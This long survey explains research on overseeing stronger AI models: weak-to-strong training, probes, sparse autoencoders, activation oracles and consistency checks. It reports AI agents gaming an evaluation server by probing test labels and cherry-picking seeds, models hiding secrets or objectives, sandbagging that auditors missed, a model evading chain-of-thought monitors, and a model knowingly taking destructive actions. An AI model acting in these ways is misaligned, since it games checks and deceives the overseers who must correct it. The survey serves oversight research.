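*Guiding Through Complexity* (2025) questions whether correct labels for easy tasks are the right ones to collect. On several hard mathematics benchmarks, training on full-length solutions could beat training on correct solutions to easier subtasks, even when 90% of the full-length solutions ended in a wrong answer. The share of wrong steps mattered more than the share of wrong final answers. This is plausible, since a long solution with one mistake near the end still shows how to approach a hard problem.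 But to use this finding, an overseer has to know that most of the steps are sound, and on a hard problem that may be no easier than knowing the answer.

### What the weak labels added

Hase and colleagues had a good reason for using a measure other than the performance gap recovered. That measure uses the weak supervisor's score as its baseline, so it counts anything the strong model could already do without the labels as a gain from them.

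A high performance gap recovered is hard to interpret without the strong model's score before fine-tuning. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice answers from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher scored 43.1%, the student 74.7%, and the same strong model trained on correct answers 81.2%. By Burns and colleagues' formula, the student recovered 83% of the gap between the teacher and the model trained on correct answers. But the strong model had scored 73.8% before fine-tuning, so the teacher's answers added less than one point, or 12% of what correct answers added.

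Uzunoğlu and colleagues discard the teacher's answers that are probably wrong. They train a small classifier, in effect a probe, to predict from the teacher's activations whether its answer is right. The classifier learns from a benchmark with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. On multiple-choice questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92, and 98% of the answers it kept were correct. Trained on these answers, the 13-billion-parameter student reached 80.9%, almost the same as when trained on correct answers. Across eight students of different sizes, training on filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels in five cases, better in one and worse in two.

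Training the filtering classifier still requires correct answers to a related set of questions. The method therefore resembles easy-to-hard generalization, except that the reliable labels train the classifier instead of the student. The classifier did not transfer well when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs the weak supervisor's activations as input, so the method applies directly only when that supervisor is a model and not a human reviewer.

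### Learning from what changed in the teacher

Much of the recent work trains the strong model on something other than the weak model's answers. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers and, at every step, learns to match the probabilities the teacher would give each possible next token (a word or part of a word). This works well when the teacher is stronger than the student, but a student with a weaker teacher learns the teacher's limitations along with its skills.

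In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a small mathematics model whose score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, had risen from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning. A larger student model began at 56.7%, and ordinary distillation from the small model lowered the student's score to about 50%.

Their alternative is to compare the small model with its own earlier version, and to transfer only the difference that reinforcement learning made. For a response y to a prompt x, this is:

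shift(y, x) = log(probability of y after training) − log(probability of y before training)

The method works token by token. If training raised the small model's probability of a token from 10% to 30%, the shift is log 3, or about 1.1, and the student learns to use that token more often in the same place. If the probability was high both before and after training, the shift is close to zero and the token has little effect on the student. A penalty keeps the student from moving too far from where it started. With this method, the larger student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and another strong student's rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

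There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Under the usual form of reinforcement learning, which also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, a fully trained model's shift equals the reward it was trained on, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. So the student is, in effect, training on the small model's reward. But that reward came from mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The method makes it easier to reuse an existing verification advantage, but doesn't help where there is none.

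### Weak critics in place of weak labellers

A supervisor who can't answer a question may still notice that an answer has skipped a condition. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem or find every error, as long as it doesn't mislead the strong model.

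This assumes that criticising an answer is easier than producing one, which restores part of the verification advantage. The assumption is weaker than RLHF's because the critic doesn't have to judge whether the final answer is right. But it can still fail. When the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, most of the benefit on hard science questions disappeared.

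The gains vary a lot by task. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. On 60 AIME problems it rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, which is two more problems solved. Part of the improvement might come from giving the strong model a second attempt, since it was never tested on revising its answer without a critique.

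Jin and colleagues also train the strong model to answer as it would have after a good critique. They keep only critiques that pass an additional check for relevance and usefulness and lead to a correct revised answer. This selection requires ground truth, which the method was supposed to do without. In the science experiment, average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round of training. An overseer without the answers would not have known which round to stop at.

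### Setting AI agents the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which AI agents did the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters, a strong one with 4 billion, and the task of predicting which of two chat responses people preferred. This is the same kind of task as the reward modelling on which OpenAI's students had done so badly. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and a server returned the performance gap recovered by each attempt.

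Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human result. The second method the researchers tried on these tasks scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

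The 0.97 result needs some caution because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and the server scored each one against the correct labels. Their search therefore used information that the method is meant to do without. They also found ways to game the score. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others changed their prediction on a single test question and learned the answer from whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. The transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence, since the researchers allowed the agents' methods to be retuned for the new tasks but not redesigned.

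The gains did not carry over to a production model when Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and data about which responses people found helpful. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, while the best had reached 0.97. If the technical report is right, the test provides little evidence of how the best method would perform on a production model.

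The method Wen and colleagues tried resembles the confidence loss. They asked the strong model which response was better, using several differently worded prompts, and used its answers to estimate how likely each weak label was to be wrong. They then combined the weak label and the strong model's answers into a corrected label, trained the student on the corrected labels, and repeated the process with the student's improved predictions. On the production data, the strong model's initial preferences were too slight to correct much. They suspect their prompting was too crude, since the model had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first.

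## Reading knowledge from a model's internals

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a probe on its activations. The probe's answers were more accurate than the model's own. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what neural networks compute internally, hope to use such gaps for oversight by looking for the better answer inside the model instead of training the model to give it.

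ARC argued that a predictor could not foresee a rigged camera's footage without representing the rigging. The same reasoning applies to a model's actions, even if training on approval has shaped its answers. Suppose the code model assures the reviewer that a program is sound, then deliberately avoids giving it an empty list, which would crash it. The model could only avoid the crash by representing the flaw somewhere in its computation. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a model must represent its knowledge internally to act on it.

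Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a reading of that representation would be useful even if it were no more accurate than the reviewer, as long as it made different mistakes. If the reviewer misses 30% of flaws and a probe independently misses 30%, only 9% escape both.

Even if the information is present, as the premise implies, existing tools may not be able to find it. The network's later layers can use information in forms that a simple classifier, or a person reading a list of words, would miss. So the approach also assumes that the relevant knowledge is represented in a form the tool can detect, and only experiments can support that assumption.

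### Training a probe

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. To build a *linear probe* for flawed code, a researcher picks one layer, runs the model on snippets already known to be flawed or sound, and records the activations at the end of each snippet. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for this formula:

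probability of a flaw = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The method picks the weights that best fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't just memorise the examples.

An even simpler method sets the weights to the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (4, 1) for flawed snippets and (1, 1) for sound ones. The weights would be (3, 0). A new snippet with activations (3, 5) would score 3 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 9. This is above 7.5, the score of the midpoint between the averages, so the probe would classify the snippet as flawed.

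The researcher also needs a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) trained a lie-detecting probe on 306 pairs of short conversations. The model's reply is the same in both conversations of a pair, for instance that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but the user asks for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The probe therefore can't rely on the wording of the reply, though it might learn to detect an instruction to lie rather than a falsehood. The team then scored 10,000 ordinary chat examples and set the threshold so that 1% of them would trigger the alarm.

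When lies are rare, even a probe with a 1% false alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If one response in a thousand is a lie and the probe catches 80% of lies, then among 100,000 responses it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags about 1,000.

### Models that err on cue

To test whether a probe can recover the truth from a model that outputs something else, researchers need a model that can be shown to have the right answer. Mallen and colleagues made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. The training labels were correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic but wrong rule if it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 41 = 64 and accepts 23 + 41 = 74.

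The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who has reliable labels only for easy cases and must judge hard cases on which the model's output is wrong. It also reproduces the ambiguity between ARC's two reporters. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Testing on Bob's questions, where the two differ, shows which one the probe learned.

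The probes mostly tracked the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers, closer to the output, they sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer that is nearly as informative as the best one, meaning that its AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5. If the best layer reaches 0.90, an earlier one with 0.88 qualifies. An overseer needs labels only for the trusted questions to apply this rule.

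The best method ran the model on each question twice, once with each possible answer appended, and trained logistic regression on both sets of activations together. It reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, which served as the ceiling, scored 0.87. The method recovered 75% of the gap between these two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

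When the researchers trained a probe on correct labels for Bob's own questions, it recovered 98% of the gap. The right answers were therefore almost as readable in Bob's contexts as in Alice's, and most of the missing quarter came from having to find them without such labels, as an overseer must.

These results are encouraging, but they varied a good deal around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on review sentiment but only 40% on science questions. It also recovered somewhat less when the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights (69%) than when they added a small set of new ones (76%). More importantly, the training gave these models no reason to hide the truth. They had learned two rules and a cue for switching between them, which may make the correct answer unusually easy to find.

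The closest practical use would be in code review. Mallen and colleagues suggest training a probe on programs whose security flaws people can confirm, then applying it to more complicated code that a model has learned to write badly.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for and could label. To discover what else a model represents, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of reusable parts:

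h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a *feature*, and each a is the strength of that feature in the given case. In the basic version, training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so a few features have to account for each list of activations. Training uses no labels. Researchers hope that features which are rarely needed, and needed together only in certain contexts, will correspond to concepts.

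Somebody then has to work out what each feature stands for. Researchers look at the texts in which it is strongest, or ask a language model what those texts have in common. Since hundreds of features may be active in a single conversation, they also have to choose which to read. Cywiński and colleagues rank them by this score:

score = average strength in the prompt × log(1 / share of all text in which the feature is active)

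A feature with average strength 2 that is active in half of all text scores 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.4. A feature with average strength 1 that is active in a thousandth of all text scores 1 × ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, which puts it at the top of the list.

The *logit lens* is a technique that takes much less compute and needs no second network. A language model's last step turns its final activations into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to activations from the middle of the network and lists the most probable tokens, which may include words that the model does not go on to output.

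### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues tested these tools on three kinds of model that they had fine-tuned to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second answers as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman. The third follows instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like gibberish. A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from the conversation, sometimes with the output of a tool as well.

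On ordinary conversations, the logit lens and the features both helped the auditor in most settings. As a check, the researchers ran the same tools on the original models, which had no secret. Those readings did not help the auditor except in the Base64 task, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions.

In conversations where a user asked for the secret outright, the best techniques in every setting relied on the model's outputs. In one, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned secrecy only for its role as the assistant. These methods exposed the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but nearly every technique failed to reveal the secret word.

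Cywiński and colleagues' explanation for the weaker performance of internal methods is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. The methods' premise that a model must represent what it acts on still holds, but a refusal does not act on the secret, so there may be nothing to read at that moment. An overseer therefore has to read the model's internals while it is using the knowledge.

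The internal tools looked better in an earlier draft of the same work, for which the researchers had fine-tuned two of the three kinds of model without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, so the tools found the secret word unrealistically often. For the later version, the researchers added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones. Many other tests of interpretability use models with one implanted behaviour, so they could easily have the same problem.

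### Describing activations in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replace specialised tools with a language model that answers questions about activations in plain English. The oracle begins as a copy of the model it will examine. Its training has four steps:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record activations from one of its layers.
2. They write a question for the oracle, preceded by a few placeholder question marks.
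3. As the oracle reads the placeholders, they add one recorded activation list to the oracle's own activations at each of them.
4. They adjust the oracle towards the known answer.

The third step uses the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own list of activations at a placeholder, v is the recorded one and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow. The recorded list keeps its direction but takes on the length of the oracle's own, so activations from different sources arrive on the same scale.

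The roughly one million training examples come from three kinds of task. In the first, the oracle answers questions about instructions the original model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded passage. This last task needs no human labels because the answers are already in the text. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took the equivalent of only ten hours on a single high-end processor.

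An oracle closely resembles the reporter that ARC imagined and, like it, is trained only on questions whose answers people already know or can look up. But Karvonen and colleagues tested it on questions very different from those in its training. On the secret-keeping models, it outperformed every earlier internal tool, scoring 59% against 52% on the hidden instructions and 21% against 4% on the secret word. It also matched or beat the best output-based methods on two of the three tasks, even though its training included no activations from a fine-tuned model.

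Such tools might just reconstruct the model's input text. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and then recorded activations from a prompt that contained only a name. When asked about the person's favourite food or sport, oracles for the three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Since the prompt contained none of these facts, the oracles must have picked up something the models had learned.

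The scores are still low, given that the fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. But the same models scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations do not encode the facts robustly. A model may be able to name someone's favourite food when asked without representing it every time the person's name comes up.

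The oracle's errors are also hard to spot. It often guesses wrong, and because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, it answers just as readily when it has little evidence.

### Facts that developers trained models to withhold

All of these secrets were artificial. Casademunt and colleagues studied a more natural case, language models that Chinese developers train to censor political topics. The Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or make false claims, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers generated 960 questions, kept the 100 on which one of the models was least accurate, and used 90 of them for the test.

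Fine-tuning the models on general examples of honesty, none about the censored topics, led them to reveal much of what they had withheld. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller of two Qwen3 models gave 26% of the relevant facts before the fine-tuning and 73% after it.

The simplest method for detecting false answers was also the best. The researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. The probe trained on the blue-whale pairs did nearly as well as this method on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, but it takes far less compute to run. It worked even though its training data had nothing to do with China. Most of the features the researchers examined responded only to particular words in the text, and the researchers found no evidence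 that features helped to extract the censored facts.

Reading internals thus revealed little here that a well-chosen question could not. This may be due more to how the models were censored than to the limits of the tools. The developers had trained the models to avoid certain statements, but apparently not to maintain the censorship when asked to judge those statements from another angle. Internal evidence should matter most when a model gives the same false answer however the question is asked, which these models did not do.

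### Searching for a hidden objective

In each of these experiments the auditor knew roughly what to look for. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues tested auditors who lacked this knowledge. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model through its behaviour, internals and training data.

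*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. But according to Google DeepMind, those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without such access failed. The exercise shows that a well-equipped auditor can uncover a concealed objective, but it is much weaker evidence that the teams succeeded because they read the model's internals.

Outputs are not always enough either. *AuditBench* cites an exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors who could see only outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. It also argues that a model that confesses when questioned is a poor test of auditing tools, because it is trivial to detect. It provides a wider range of models with hidden behaviours, trained to resist questioning to different degrees, so that researchers can compare their tools.

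### Words that a model is ready to use

The logit lens gives mostly meaningless results in earlier layers, because a model represents information differently there than at the end. In July 2026 Anthropic published a correction for this, the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It asks what would happen if one changed an activation slightly. The change would pass through the remaining layers and alter the final activations at the same position in the text and at every later one. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure this effect and average it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

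J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at layer ℓ)

Multiplying a list of activations h by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's own last step then turns the result into a ranking of tokens:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *norm* rescales the list, W converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities. In a single prompt, an activation may lead to a word for reasons specific to that prompt, so averaging over prompts is needed to find its general tendency to lead to that word.

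The words the lens shows often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, the lens shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has detected a bug in code it was asked to read, which a code reviewer would want to know. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens shows "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, it shows "secretly" and "trick". These readings required no labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

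In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", as though the model had recognised the situation as a test. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise displayed. This result is stronger evidence than the words alone because it indicates that the representations influenced what the model did. It does not establish whether such readings can be trusted in general.

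In its standard form, however, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues also find that most of what a model represents lies outside this set of readily expressible concepts. When the set is suppressed, the model still writes fluently and draws many inferences automatically, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. The lens could therefore miss any knowledge that the model uses only in this automatic way.

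### Use before release

Developers currently get much of their insight into a model's reasoning from its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. That source may be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, states that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, but the overview reports no readings of activations. The same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques,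 such as ones based on interpretability.

Anthropic has begun to include internal readings in its *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic describes experiments with activation oracles, features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. Its work on Claude Mythos Preview used a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the network, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary. The features included some labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

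Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. That awareness would be hard to detect from outputs, since an overseer who saw only a deleted file could not tell a mistake from a knowing violation. More knowledge might prevent a mistake, but a knowing violation needs a different remedy.

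## Using consistency between answers in place of correct labels

Researchers usually need examples with trustworthy labels to train a probe. A *consistency check* needs no labels because it only tests whether several answers can all be right together, not which of them are right.

Suppose the code reviewer asks the model whether a program runs without errors on every input, and then asks what happens when the input is an empty list. If the model answers that the program never fails, but also that an empty list makes it crash, the reviewer can tell without reading the code that at least one of the answers is wrong.

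The argument for relying on such checks is that true statements all describe the same world, so they can't contradict one another. A false statement will eventually contradict another answer unless the model also gives matching false answers about its consequences. A model that passes off the crashing program as sound also has to misreport what the program returns for an empty list, what the error log would show, and whether it is safe to call the program from another one, whereas an honest model only has to answer each question. The method still relies on a verification advantage, but a much smaller one than usual, because it is often easy to see that two answers conflict even when it is hard to judge either one.

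### Checking a chess engine that no person can beat

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general framework. It uses two relations that a person can verify: P, which holds between some inputs, and Q, which must then hold between the correct outputs. A model f is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

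In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

Chess engines make a good test because they play far better than people, who therefore can't judge whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. The researchers used Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win), with 0 for a draw. They applied four rules that an amateur can follow. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no possibility of castling shouldn't change the evaluation. Neither should swapping the two players' positions, or playing a move when it is the only legal one. Playing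 the move that the engine considers best should barely change the evaluation.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation shifts by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the players | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

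A shift of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Shifts that large occurred in only 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, but that is about 180 positions in which a superhuman engine was badly wrong at least once. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move let White threaten checkmate.

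Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, so stronger play brought more consistency, but slowly. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. An overseer who only samples at random could easily conclude that a strong model has no such failures left.

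Training a model to pass a few consistency checks may fix only the inconsistencies those checks measure. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and for its opposite should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions. When Fluri and colleagues told the model to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, this fell to 2.9%. But the share of questions on which rewording changed the forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fluri and colleagues treat this as only a small piece of evidence, and they note that a model could pass every check and still be wrong.

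### A probe trained without labels

A check can reject a set of answers, but it can't supply a better set. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to find answers inside the model. (Collin Burns went on to lead OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments the following year.) Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, trains a probe in four steps:

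1. Write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true and the other is false.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe might simply learn which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the two sets of activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each version is true.

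With no labels to fit, the probe instead minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one probability is close to zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If both are 0, the second term is 0 but the first is 1. To answer a new question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example, this gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

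Neither term determines whether a high output from the probe means "true" or "false". A probe that gets every statement wrong can therefore have the same loss as a perfect probe. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better score, although they describe how one could in principle choose between the readings without labels.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The four-point gain over the models' own answers is modest, but in 2022 it was surprising that a probe could reach this accuracy without using labels or the model's answers.

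The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have confused it more than the false answers did. The result therefore may not show that a probe can find the truth while the model outputs falsehoods.

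### Labels that predict one another

CCS has a weakness because many prominent features besides truth can belong to a statement and not to its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept the argument that CCS often fails for this reason, and they add a more demanding test. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), labels every statement in a set true or false and looks for a labeling in which the model could guess each label from the others.

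To test a label, ICM shows a pretrained model all the other statements with their labels, and reads off the probability it gives this one. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, such as whether a piece of arithmetic is correct, each label should be easy to guess from the rest. If someone assigned them by flipping a coin, it won't be. The full score is

score = α × Σ log P(label i | statement i, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

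The sum measures *mutual predictability*, and α, usually set to 50, sets its weight. Very simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, for example that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right, or that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

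1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. Hacking them means passing them without doing what they are meant to check. Exactly one of the first two statements should be true, and exactly one of the last two. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity the four labels within each labelling have the same probability.

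| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.98 | −0.08 | 4 | −8.0 |

The first three labellings all satisfy the consistency rules, so those rules can't be used to choose between them. The third is hard to predict because it marks both honesty and cheating on tests as acceptable. The second is systematic, and is what you would get by reading "harmless" as "harmful". It scores lower than the first only because the model has already learned roughly what "harmless" means.

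The last row shows a problem because, after three statements labelled "true", the model assigns high probability to a fourth "true" label, and the penalty for contradictions is too small to outweigh this. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

Even for a few dozen statements there are far too many labellings to try them all. ICM starts with about eight statements, labels them at random, and then repeats the following steps:

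1. Pick a statement, which may already have a label. Statements related to ones with labels are more likely to come up.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two statements involved and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change anyway with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in the score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and gradually declines.

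The fourth step keeps the search from getting stuck with a poor early choice. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration, but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Because the search can revisit old labels, it usually recovers from a bad start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. Once the labels are complete, the researchers fine-tune the model on them or put them in its prompt as examples.

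### Matching human labels, and failing on the sun

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Meta's Llama models. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. The figures are the percentage of correct answers after training on each kind of label, except for CCS, where they are the accuracy of the probe.

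| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct answers) | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct answers) | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human judgments) | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct answers) | not tested |

To test whether models would do as well on these tasks with any equally inaccurate labels, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until the set was exactly as inaccurate as ICM's. Models given these labels as examples did substantially worse. ICM's mistakes seem to do less harm because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

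The gender task is the most relevant to an overseer who is less capable than the model. The labels that five human annotators agreed on were right only 60% of the time, while the model with ICM's labels was right 80% of the time. Prompting the model with human labels did not bring out its full ability. The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs an AI system for this task, but it is a real case in which ignoring people's judgments worked better than using them.

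The researchers then tried the method at commercial scale. They used a faster version of ICM to have the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, and then trained an assistant against the reward model. They trained another assistant the same way, but with the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants did equally well on average, though the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

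A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the result shows that the assistants were equally good at satisfying another reward model. Wen and colleagues also tested the two Sonnet reward models directly, and there the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. On two hard sets of questions most reward models were close to guessing, while this one reached 66%. Good human labels can evidently contain something that the model would not have come up with by itself. (In June 2025, Anthropic's summary of the first version, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had reported the experiment with a smaller assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which beat its human-supervised counterpart.)

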